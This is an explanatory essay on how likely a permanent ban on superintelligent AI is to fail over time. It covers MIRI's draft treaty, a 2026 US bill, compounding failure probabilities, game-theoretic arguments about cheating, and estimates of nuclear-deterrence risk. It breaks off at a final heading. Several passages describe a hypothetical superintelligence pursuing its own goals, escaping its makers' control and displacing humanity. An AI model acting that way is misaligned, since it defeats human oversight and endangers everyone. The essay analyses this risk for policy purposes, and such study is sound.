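# How likely a permanent ban on a technology is to fail over time

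## What a permanent ban is and what counts as its failure

A permanent ban on a technology is a binding rule that forbids people to build it and has no end date. Governments already have a few open-ended prohibitions. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 outlaws nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and many countries forbid human cloning. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have called for a worldwide ban on the most capable forms of artificial intelligence.

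One objection to a permanent ban, whether or not the ban is a good idea, is that it has to hold every year, forever, and human institutions rarely last that long. How strong this objection is depends on what the ban forbids and what counts as failure.

### What advocates want to prohibit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty with a long defence attached. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

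They fear ASI most. Today's training methods adjust billions of numerical weights automatically, and nobody can directly set the finished system's goals, so a system far more capable than people might pursue goals of its own and permanently displace humanity. They would also stop development before AGI, because an AGI able to automate AI research might lead to ASI within months or a few years. Most AI in use today would stay legal, since the draft leaves existing models in service and explicitly exempts narrow tools such as self-driving cars.

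The demand for a ban without an end date predates this draft. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought six months far too short. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* (2023), an article for TIME, he asked for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model and lower the cap as algorithms improve. They would also track every graphics processor sold and would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

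Yudkowsky left out an end date because nobody can set a date for solving the safety problem. Researchers needed more than sixty years to get from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making a superhuman system safe could reasonably take at least half as long. They also couldn't proceed by trial and error, since in his view the first serious mistake would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Scher and colleagues argue instead that a five-year pause might reduce the risk a good deal or might be too short, and that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still choose a shorter one.

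The MIRI draft would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low by industry standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Anyone with more computing hardware than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, because these would let a developer reach the same capability with less computing. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce these rules, at first through diplomacy and sanctions.

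Barnett and Scher (2025) propose two steps in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI research agenda. Governments would first build the legal and technical means to stop AI development, which Barnett and Scher call an Off Switch. Governments could then use it to impose a Halt, a global moratorium that lasts until the field has "justified confidence" that it can continue without catastrophic risk. Reaching that confidence might take decades. Barnett and Scher list being "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of their preferred scenario.

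MIRI wants a ban that has no end date but would no longer be needed once a certain condition is met. In practice, this may differ little from a ban meant to last forever. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, a 2023 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers probably could not prove a new system safe within decades, "or perhaps even centuries", and that governments would likely extend a temporary pause by default.

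### Where matters stand in December 2026

No binding international ban on AGI or superintelligence exists, and the United States has no national one. In September 2026, however, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill would ban superintelligent AI permanently, pause other advanced development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements to the same end. Some violations could bring up to twenty years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

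The bill defines superintelligence much more broadly than MIRI does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's short summary of the bill, counts as superintelligent any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion would cover much of what other people call AGI. This affects how likely a permanent ban is to last, because a ban with a lower threshold has more to hold back, and developers will reach the threshold sooner.

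The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections, and from January they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still calls the shape of any AI legislation "as yet unclear". President Trump remains opposed and has declared himself against "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

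Voluntary commitments fill some of the gap. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September, which consists mainly of safety assessments by internal and external auditors, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On 30 November Anthropic went a little further on its own. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the company would delay the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve its successors. OpenAI's leaders wrote on the same day in favour of "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Measures like these may slow development or make it easier to inspect, but they leave superintelligence legal, and companies can abandon them without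 breaking the law.

International diplomacy has not got much further. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a common framework for AI risks within a year. *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*, in the Berliner Zeitung, called the closing declaration a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes this agreement, and it would not restrict what anyone builds.

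Campaigners want governments to act before another accident forces them to, as Miotti (2026) urged in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. But nobody has enacted such a ban yet, so it has no record of its own from which to estimate a failure rate.

### Measuring the risk of failure

The terms for such claims come from the statistics of things that break. Suppose a café buys 100 glasses in January, and ten break by the end of the year. The **annual failure probability**, which is the chance that a glass that is whole at the start of a year breaks during it, is 10%. If nine of the remaining 90 break in the second year, the probability is still 10%, because only the glasses that were whole at the start of that year count.

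The **survival probability** is the chance that a glass is still whole at a given date. For the café's glasses, it was 90% after one year and 81% after two. A survival probability can never rise over time.

The **hazard rate** is the glass's risk of breaking at a given moment, given that it has lasted until then. It is high on a Saturday evening, when the staff are rushing, and close to zero at four in the morning. The annual failure probability combines the risk from busy and quiet hours.

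A ban's annual failure probability is the chance that it fails irreversibly in the coming year, given that it has survived so far. Its hazard rate might jump during a war, or after a discovery that makes training much cheaper, and fall again in calmer times. Whether a ban has failed is more open to dispute than whether a glass has broken, and much of the confusion over permanence comes from using the word "failure" for very different events.

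### Breach, lapse and irreversible failure

A **breach** is a violation of the ban that others may still detect and stop. For example, a ministry in a member state might start a forbidden training run in an undeclared hall. If inspectors find the run through the hall's electricity use and seize the chips in the third week, the ministry has breached the ban, but the ban is still in force.

A **lapse** is a period in which the ban is not in force but nobody has yet built the technology. Suppose a new government withdraws a major power from the treaty and the other members stop enforcing it. Two years later a frightened successor rejoins, before any laboratory has built superintelligence. The ban is back in force, but it is weaker than before. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, developers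 would need about a ninth as much computing after a two-year lapse, and the treaty's old ceiling on computing would permit far more capable systems.

An **irreversible failure** occurs when someone builds the forbidden technology and nobody can take it back. In the example of the undeclared hall, the inspectors would arrive after the run had finished and the system had spread to machines in a dozen countries, so seizing the chips would not undo the failure.

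A ban can fail irreversibly without being breached. A treaty has to forbid something inspectors can measure, such as training above 10^24 FLOP, rather than superintelligence itself, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* estimates, from one calculation of the human brain's computing power, that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP, the same limit the MIRI draft sets. A laboratory could in principle obey every limit on computing and still build what the treaty exists to prevent, which is a large part of why the draft also restricts research.

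The argument about permanence concerns only irreversible failure. A ban can go through ten breaches and two lapses and still be in force a century later, because governments have a chance to repair it after each one. An irreversible failure is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that a process can enter but never leave. Counting violations is therefore not enough to estimate the annual probability of failure, which also depends on how often a breach or lapse leads to a finished system. That probability may be far smaller than the probability of a violation.

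Nuclear arms control shows that a treaty can survive a violation when the violation is not final. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that North Korea flouted international law to build nuclear weapons and has never used them against its enemies. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived the North Korean bomb. It recognises five nuclear-armed states, so it never aimed at a world without nuclear weapons from its first day, and one more such state is a serious loss but does not end the treaty's purpose. A bomb also does its damage only when somebody sets it off, and the threat of retaliation gives every owner a reason not to.

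An AI ban fails if anyone builds even one superintelligence. If Yudkowsky is right about the danger, that system would cause harm without anyone deciding to use it, because it would act on its own and its makers could not control it. Retaliation against them would then come too late to prevent the harm.

That last step is open to dispute. The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the case for catastrophe was abstract and thinly supported, noted that GPT-4 already seemed to act on most of the nuances of human morality, and would not have been surprised if most advanced AIs turned out more ethical than the great majority of people. If so, the end of a ban might be harmless or even welcome, but it would still be irreversible. The same critic expected that people could copy a trained AGI cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices, and no government could hope to collect all the copies.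 The claim that bans cannot last requires only that a ban can't be restored once it fails, whether or not the results are bad.

According to the compounding argument, a single irreversible failure is enough to end a permanent ban. So if the annual probability of such a failure never falls below some fixed level above zero, however small, the ban's chance of surviving approaches zero over time.

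## How a small yearly chance adds up to near-certain failure

Suppose a ban has a 1% chance of failing irreversibly in any given year. It then has a 99% chance of surviving the first year. To last two years it has to survive the first and then the second, and the chance of that is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. Each further year multiplies the result by 0.99 again. If p is the annual failure probability and stays the same every year, the survival probability after N years is

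(1 − p)^N

A ban with a 1% chance of failing each year has about a 63% chance of failing within 100 years. Adding the yearly chances would give 100%, which is too high because a ban can fail only once, so the risk in year 80 matters only if the ban has survived the first 79.

| Annual failure probability | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 500 years | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
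| 0.1% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% | about 693 years |
| 1% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.7% | about 69 years |
| 5% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | under 1 in 100 billion | about 13.5 years |

A government could easily ignore a 1% yearly chance of failure, because the ban would have a 96% chance of surviving a four-year term of office. Over a century, though, the ban would probably fail. At a yearly chance of 0.1% it would probably last more than five centuries, while at 5% it would probably fail within 30 years.

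The half-life is the value of N at which the formula equals one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p). Dividing 70 by the yearly chance in per cent gives a quick estimate. Investors use the same rule to estimate how long their money will take to double.

A 50% chance of holding is too low a standard for a ban meant to prevent a catastrophe. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used the same formula to explain why AI programs fail more often at longer tasks. He calculated that, with a constant failure rate, the chance of success stays above 90% for only about a seventh of the half-life, and above 99% for about a seventieth. A ban with a 1% yearly chance of failing therefore has a half-life of 69 years, but its chance of still being in place stays above 90% for only about ten years and above 99% for about one.

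A constant yearly chance of failure also means that a ban does not become more secure with age. Ord notes that the half-life of such a process is the median remaining lifespan from any starting point. A ban with a 69-year half-life that has already lasted 200 years still has an even chance of failing within the next 69.

### The continuous form

A ban can fail on any day of the year, and the hazard rate takes account of this. If λ is a constant hazard rate per year and t is the time in years, cutting the year into ever thinner slices turns the yearly formula into

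e^(−λt)

where e is about 2.718. For small risks the two versions hardly differ, since a yearly chance of 1% corresponds to a hazard rate of 1.005% a year. At 5% the hazard rate is 5.13%.

The continuous form is more useful when the risk changes over time. The probability that a ban survives is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the hazard rate summed over the whole period. A cumulative hazard of 1 leaves a ban with a 37% chance of survival, whether it comes from a century at 1% a year or a decade at 10% a year.

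### How small the yearly chance has to be

Governments could also choose how likely they want a ban to survive and calculate the yearly chance of failure that allows. For a ban to survive N years with probability S, its yearly chance of failure can be at most 1 − S^(1/N). A 90% chance of survival allows a yearly chance of failure of about 0.105% (one in 950) over a century, or about 0.0105% (one in 9,500) over a millennium.

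A ban that must last ten times as long needs a yearly chance of failure about a tenth as large to keep the same total risk. Cutting the risk of failure over a single century from 10% to 1% requires roughly the same reduction, to about 0.01% a year.

### Many countries, one ban

A worldwide ban fails if any one state breaks it. Suppose ten states could each build the forbidden technology, and each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.999^10, or 99.0%, so the ban has about a 1% chance of failing each year. Its chance of surviving a century is 37%, compared with 90% if only one state could build the technology.

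To get back to a 90% chance that the ban lasts a century, each of the ten states would have to cut its own chance of breaking it to about 0.0105% a year. A single state would need the same figure for a ban of a thousand years, because both cases add up to 1,000 years of risk. Companies and private groups also add to the risk if they can get enough computing power.

States probably differ in how likely they are to break a ban, and the riskiest one can matter more than all the others combined. If nine states each have a 0.01% chance of breaking it in a given year and a tenth has a 2% chance, the chance that at least one does is about 2.1%. Making the nine perfectly reliable would only lower it to 2%. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of a ban's safety if the government most likely to break it hasn't signed.

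This calculation treats the states' chances within a year as independent, and they may not be. A leaked discovery could let several states succeed in the same year, and since one success is enough for the ban to fail, this overlap reduces the total chance of failure that year. For ten states at 0.1% each, the total is between 0.1%, if they always succeed together, and 1%, if no two ever do. But if rumours of one secret project frighten other governments into starting their own, each state's chance rises above 0.1%, which increases the total.

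### What the argument assumes

The formula is an argument against a ban only if the ban is permanent, its failure is irreversible, and the yearly chance of failure does not shrink towards zero.

Suppose instead that failure is always reversible. If a ban had a 1% chance of lapsing each year, and governments had a 20% chance of restoring it in each year that it was out of force, it would be in force about 95% of the time in the long run. If somebody could build the technology during a lapse and make the failure irreversible, the chance of permanent failure would again build up over time, but more slowly. With a 2% chance of that in each year of lapse, the ban would fail irreversibly at a rate of only about 0.1% a year.

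An end date limits the number of years over which the risk builds up. If a ban only needs to last 50 years and has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 60% chance of lasting that long.

The yearly chance of failure can vary. If it never falls below some floor c above zero, the ban's probability of surviving N years is at most (1 − c)^N, which approaches zero however small c is. The floor doesn't have to apply every year. A ban that has no chance of failing in nine years out of every ten, and a 1% chance in the tenth, still fails eventually, with a half-life of about 690 years. If the yearly chance keeps falling fast enough, however, the survival probability levels off above zero.

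### Whether the years have to be independent

Multiplying the yearly chances together doesn't require the years to be independent. Independence would be a bad assumption in politics, since a treaty that has just come through a crisis may be stronger for it, or close to collapse.

Drawing cards from a pack shows why. The chance of drawing three cards without an ace is 48/52 × 47/51 × 46/50, or about 78%. The draws depend on one another, because each card that leaves the pack changes the odds for the next. The multiplication is still exact, because each fraction already allows for the cards drawn before it. In the same way, the probability that a ban survives N years is always

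(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

as long as each p is the chance of failure in that year given that the ban has survived all the earlier ones. The annual failure probability has this condition built into its definition.

Replacing these conditional chances with an overall average is a mistake. Suppose each decade has a 10% chance of bringing a great-power crisis, and the ban has a 10% chance of failing in each year of a crisis decade but no chance of failing in other decades. The average yearly chance of failure is then 1%, the same as in the middle row of the table. But the ban has a 35% chance of surviving a crisis decade and is certain to survive a calm one, so its chance of surviving any given decade is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.35, or about 93.5%. Its chance of surviving a century is therefore 51%, well above the 37% in the table.

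Clustering improves the ban's chance of survival because the ban can fail only once, so any risk left in a bad decade after it fails has no effect. A ban still standing in the tenth year of a decade is probably not in a crisis, and its chance of failing that year is about 0.4%. Multiplying each year's chance of survival, given that the ban has lasted until then, gives 51% without any special adjustment. Clustering slows the decline but doesn't stop it, and the chance of surviving 500 years is only about 3%. Clustering also makes a good record easier to misread. In this example, there is a 73% chance that the first thirty years pass without a crisis, and a government could mistake that for proof that the ban is safe.

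Not knowing the yearly chance of failure has a similar effect. Ord points out that the chance of survival declines more slowly under a mixture of constant failure rates than under a single constant rate. Suppose a ban is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 0.1% yearly chance of failure, or fragile, with a 1.9% chance. The average is again 1%, but the ban has a 53% chance of surviving a century and a 30% chance of surviving 500 years, compared with the table's 0.7% for 500 years at a constant 1%. Nearly all of that 30% comes from the possibility that the ban is sturdy.

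If this ban lasts a century, there is an 86% probability that it is sturdy, and a sensible observer's estimate of the yearly chance of failure drops from 1% to about 0.35%, even though the ban itself hasn't changed. The estimate can never drop below 0.1%, so the survival probability still approaches zero. But someone who thinks the yearly chance is "around 1%, give or take" should not quote the table's figure for 500 years.

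### The argument as applied to AI

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a 2026 essay on the online forum LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence. Its author takes the danger seriously but thinks no agreement to hold back could last, whether a voluntary moratorium or a binding treaty.

The essay starts from the Folk Theorem, a result in game theory about players who deal with each other repeatedly. A player who could gain by cheating today may still cooperate, because by cheating it would lose the benefits of cooperation in all later rounds. The author credits this logic with preventing nuclear war. In the race to superintelligence, however, a single success ends the game. A player could win by becoming capable enough that its lead helps it pull further ahead until rivals give up competing, even if it didn't control the whole world at once.

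The essay makes the compounding argument in a footnote. The game can go on forever only if the chances that somebody reaches this level in each period add up to a finite total. The essay claims that they do not, because computing power grows, more actors join the race and AI gets better, so the chance per period is "likely bounded away from 0 or increasing". The probability that the game continues forever is therefore zero.

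The mathematics in this step is right, but it depends on the yearly chance of failure never falling below some fixed level above zero. That is an empirical claim, and the essay supports it only with that short list of trends.

Those trends apply to a race without a working ban. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to hold them down. It might not succeed, but a forecast of its chances can't just reuse the growth rates of an industry that is free to expand. The number of actors could fall as well as rise. If only a few states can make or buy the necessary chips, a treaty that controls the supply leaves fewer of them able to cheat.

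There are better reasons to expect the risk to rise. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns of a growing overhang, the gap between the computing power that exists and the amount developers may use. As long as factories keep making better chips, someone who broke the ban in its fiftieth year could make a much bigger leap than someone who broke it in its fifth. If the hazard rate began at 0.1% a year and doubled every 20 years, the ban would have a 41% chance of surviving a century, compared with about 90% if the rate stayed constant. Its chance of surviving 150 years would be about 0.5%.

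*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* also argues that each bit of secret progress makes the rest easier, so a country that has started cheating has more and more reason to continue. Other countries know this, so the probability that some rival "has already begun" to cheat keeps rising. But that probability is cumulative, and it would rise even if the ban were getting safer, just as the share of the café's glasses that have broken by a given date goes up every year, however careful the staff become. Showing that the annual probability of failure isn't falling would require evidence about new attempts, or about how often an attempt succeeds.

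### Why anyone would break the ban

The ratchet matters to the essay's larger claim that the agreement would collapse immediately. The author argues that if everybody knows someone will eventually win the race, everybody has to start cheating today. That conclusion doesn't follow from the compounding formula.

The standard Folk Theorem can apply even to a game that is certain to end eventually, contrary to the paper's claim that it requires a positive probability of the game going on forever. Suppose a ban is worth one unit a year to a country and has a 1% chance each year of ending for reasons outside that country's control. The ban is certain to end at some point, but the country can still expect about 99 more units of benefit if it keeps the ban, so it has a reason to cheat only if it would gain more than that by cheating.

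According to the essay's footnote, the theorem can handle accidental endings like these, but superintelligence is different because the player who ends the game does so on purpose and collects the prize. The argument then depends on the size of the prize, which the essay treats as finite but "astronomically large".

Because nobody can know how likely a rival is to cheat, the paper models governments as choosing by minimax regret. For each option, they consider the most they could lose compared with having chosen differently, then pick the option where that loss is smallest. A country that keeps the ban might find that a rival has secretly won, which would leave it permanently subordinate. A country that breaks the ban might get caught and face sanctions or military strikes, which the paper treats as a limited loss. On these assumptions every government should cheat, though the paper acknowledges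 in a footnote that this conclusion is open to challenge if the punishment could be nuclear war.

One reader objected in the comments that the winner might be the AI. If superintelligence escapes its makers' control, the country that builds it loses along with everyone else, so it has no reason to hurry. The author replied that the model assumes winning is worth having, and that a serious risk of disaster would make the prize a gamble. A government that agrees with Yudkowsky about the danger has little motive to break the ban, so the essay's argument can't rest on every state waiting for its chance.

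The concession is smaller if some governments don't agree. The author's main worry, in the same exchange, is that the actors most willing to cut corners would be the most likely to violate a pause. In the example of the ten unequal states, nine frightened governments do little for a ban if the tenth thinks the danger is a myth.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a companion essay by the same author, makes it harder to be confident about any of these chances. It argues that evidence can't settle how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Astronomers with different starting assumptions will come to agree on roughly the same odds of an asteroid strike, because each new observation of an orbit bears directly on the answer. But another year without an AI catastrophe fits a theory in which disaster is coming just as well as one in which it isn't. The author thinks that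 even a thousand uneventful years would leave people with the opinions they started with.

If that were true of bans as well, nobody could know whether the yearly chance of failure stays above a floor or sinks towards zero. The claim in the footnote would then be unsupported, because it is about how that chance changes over time. The minimax argument might still hold, because it requires only the possibility that a rival will cheat and succeed.

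The companion essay's reasoning is strongest for theories that make the same predictions until the disaster arrives, such as a theory that the risk is zero now and jumps in 2150. It doesn't apply to theories that give different risks for every year. A ban with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has about a 90% chance of lasting a century, while a ban with a 5% chance of failing each year has a 0.6% chance, so a century of survival would be strong evidence against the higher figure.

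## Estimating the yearly chance when failures are rare

There is no AI ban to learn from, so the closest case with a long history is nuclear deterrence, the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Like a ban, deterrence has to work every year, and a single failure could be catastrophic. Since at least 1960, people have argued that deterrence must eventually fail if it carries even a small risk each year. They have had to estimate that risk even though nuclear weapons have never been used in a war between nuclear-armed states.

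### A certainty that did not come true

C. P. Snow made the compounding argument without numbers in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science* (1960). Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a chemist and spent twenty years as a government official, said that scientists knew "with the certainty of statistical truth" that if enough states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness.

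He then said that governments could restrict nuclear arms, beginning with an agreement to stop tests, and live with a limited risk. If they did not, the American and Soviet arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He called this second outcome a certainty.

It didn't happen. In the preface to *Atomic Obsession*, the political scientist John Mueller lists the forecast among the many nuclear fears that never came true, but he leaves out Snow's condition. The condition matters because governments did agree to a partial test ban in 1963, but it does little to excuse the failed forecast. Snow himself considered a test agreement only a token first step. The treaty left underground tests legal, the arms race went on, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

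Snow overestimated the yearly risk. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, a forecaster has to believe that the chance is about 37% each year, and Snow offered no evidence for a rate that high. His general point, that a small risk adds up, would hold even at 1% a year, but there would then be a 90% chance of no explosion in ten years. The absence of an explosion in the 1960s is therefore strong evidence against a rate of 37% but almost none against his general point. His mistake shows how easy it is to confuse an event that is certain eventually with one that is certain soon.

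### Hellman's chain of events

In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Stanford engineer Martin Hellman tried to estimate the failure rate of deterrence from evidence, using a method that engineers apply to nuclear reactors. Because meltdowns are too rare to count, engineers break the accident into a chain of smaller failures, estimate how often each one leads to the next, and multiply the estimates.

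To keep the analysis simple, he considered only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba. Hellman (2012), in *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope*, a handout for his students, lists the four steps:

1. Something happens that could start a major crisis.
2. The crisis follows.
3. Somebody uses a nuclear weapon.
4. The fighting grows into a full-scale nuclear war.

For the first step he counted three events in 50 years, or 6% a year. According to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009), these were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, a threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the plan for a missile-defence system in eastern Europe. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a major crisis, so he put the second step at 33%. He put the third step at 10% to 50%.

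Multiplying the probabilities of the first two steps gives a 2% yearly chance of a major crisis. Including the third gives a 0.2% to 1% yearly chance of nuclear use, or 18% to 63% over a century. Hellman compared the danger of full-scale war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, each with a 0.0001% yearly chance of catastrophic failure. That is 0.02% to 0.5% a year, so he must have put the last step, like the third, at 10% to 50%. He regarded all these figures as lower bounds, since a nuclear war could also start somewhere other than Cuba.

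The chain contains less information than it seems to. Three triggers, one of which became a crisis, amount to one crisis in 50 years, and the other two triggers don't affect the result. One crisis doesn't narrow down the true rate much, because the chance of seeing exactly one in 50 years is about 20% whether the rate is 0.5% or 5% a year.

Hellman later merged the first two steps in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a chapter in a book from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. The chapter misstates his earlier range for the third step as 1% to 50%. The published totals work only if the lower end is 10%, and changing that one judgement to 1% would make the lowest estimate ten times smaller.

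### What eighty quiet years rule out

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. If the chance of nuclear use has been the same every year since, at some rate r, the chance of 80 years in a row without nuclear use is (1 − r)^80, which falls to 5% when r is about 3.7%. At any higher rate, such a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring, so statisticians exclude those rates "at 95% confidence", but they can't exclude any lower rate. Counting only from 1955, when both superpowers had large arsenals, raises the limit to about 4.1%.

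Eighty years without a failure leave almost entirely open how likely deterrence is to last, because they are consistent with a yearly chance of failure of either 3.7% or 0.01%. Deterrence would have about a 2% chance of lasting another century at the higher rate and a 99% chance at the lower one.

The record is also weak evidence for settling less extreme disagreements. The chance of 80 years without a failure is about 45% if the yearly risk is 1%, and about 92% if it is 0.1%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, and anyone who had good reasons to believe the 1% figure beforehand can reasonably still believe it.

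A confidence limit gives the highest rate that is still plausible. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes a method from Pierre-Simon Laplace, published in 1814, that gives a single best estimate for next year instead. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in an unknown proportion, and every proportion is equally likely. If someone draws a ball n times, putting it back each time, and every ball is white, the chance that the next is black is 1/(n + 2). If a white ball stands for a year without nuclear war and a black ball for a year with one, 80 years without nuclear war give a chance of 1 in 82 for the next year.

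| Quiet years so far | Highest yearly chance not excluded at 95% confidence | Laplace's estimate for the next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% | 8.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% |

For long records, the figure in the middle column is roughly three divided by the number of quiet years. A government would need about 3,000 quiet years to show by this method that a ban's yearly chance of failure is below 0.1%.

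### What near misses add

Hellman thinks we can learn more from history than the number of years without nuclear war. His chapter compares each year to a coin toss, with tails for peace and heads for nuclear war. Every toss so far has come up tails, but an observer should worry more if the coin teetered on its edge before falling, as in a year that came close to war, than if it dropped flat.

His example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner. Until July 2000 it had never had a fatal crash, so by its record it looked safer than any other airliner. Then a tyre burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, the leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The fleet had made so few flights that this single crash made Concorde statistically the most dangerous airliner. There were warning signs much earlier, as its tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of ordinary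 jets, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank.

The nuclear record also includes near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the captain gave orders to arm the torpedo before another officer talked him out of it. In 1999 a British general in Kosovo refused an American superior's order because he feared it would lead to combat with Russian troops.

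Near misses like these are much harder to turn into probabilities than tyre counts are. Hellman's first rough estimate is a 50% chance that another officer in the British general's place would have agreed with the order, because one of the two generals involved did, but two generals are a very small sample. Somebody also stopped the chain of events in each near miss, and an optimist can count those refusals as evidence that deterrence has reliable safeguards. Near misses do show that the danger was real, which a count of years without a failure can't do, but they don't show how large it was.

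### About one per cent a year

Hellman eventually replaced the chain with a simpler method, which James Scouras, a nuclear-risk analyst at the Johns Hopkins laboratory, had suggested would suit the evidence better. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) tries to estimate the yearly chance of a full-scale nuclear war only to the nearest power of ten.

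He argues that 10% a year is too high, because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of getting through 60 years without a war. He considers 0.1% too low, because governments could then go on as they are for about 1,000 years before a war became likely. His later chapter adds that, with one Cuban missile crisis every 66 years, the world would go through about 15 such crises in those 1,000 years, and at least one would probably end in nuclear war. This leaves 1% a year, by which he means anything from about 0.3% to 3%. For a child born today who lives to 85, that range gives a 25% to 92% chance of nuclear war.

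The upper limit on the yearly chance of nuclear war follows directly from the number of years without one. The lower limit depends on how dangerous a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis is, and the people who managed that crisis disagreed widely. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and one in two. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later put them at up to one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, Kennedy's odds imply a yearly chance of about 0.5% to 0.8%, well within Hellman's range. Bundy's imply at most 0.015%, about a seventh of the figure that Hellman dismissed as too low. Smaller crises and accidents would raise both estimates.

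Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, thinks either man's estimate could be defended. Neither knew how close the submarine had come to firing its torpedo, but both could have allowed for such incidents.

Hellman also says he has informally polled about 1,000 people over ten years, and that the vast majority agreed with both his limits. Their agreement adds little evidence, since most of them were probably thinking of the same few crises.

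### Whether the rate is constant

All these estimates treat the yearly chance as constant, and Hellman admits that it wasn't. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than 10% of all the risk in the 66 years after 1955. One month is about an 800th of that period, so the danger that month would have been at least roughly 80 times the average.

He defends using a constant rate for forecasting because nobody can tell when the next such crisis will come. He calls a model in which every future year carries the same risk "perhaps the only one possible".

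This defence works if crises are short and arrive at random, because every future year then has the same chance of containing a crisis and, as far as anybody can know today, the same risk. It is weak if dangerous periods last for decades, as the Cold War did. The risky years then come in a block, as in the earlier example of the crisis decades, and a constant average makes the ban look less likely to survive a century than it is.

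In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) adjusts the yearly risk as events change. He compares the world before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to someone playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the world during the war to someone playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the yearly risk rises from 1.1% to about 17%.

Three years later the war was still going on, and nobody had used a nuclear weapon. At 17% a year, the chance of three years without nuclear use was 58%. So Hellman should have expected this outcome even if his figure was right, and his critics expected it too.

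In *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), Hellman says his 1% figure is an estimate of the risk for the next year, and that it is reasonable to extend it over the next several decades. Over a million years, he adds, major events would change the risk appreciably.

His co-author Vinton Cerf, who helped invent the internet's basic protocols, would rather not use a numerical estimate because, he says, many people find mathematical arguments confusing and others can twist an estimate to support whatever they like. He thinks luck has prevented nuclear use often enough to show that the risk is unacceptable. That may be reason enough to reduce the danger, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether an arrangement is likely to last 50 years or 500.

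### Scouras's doubts

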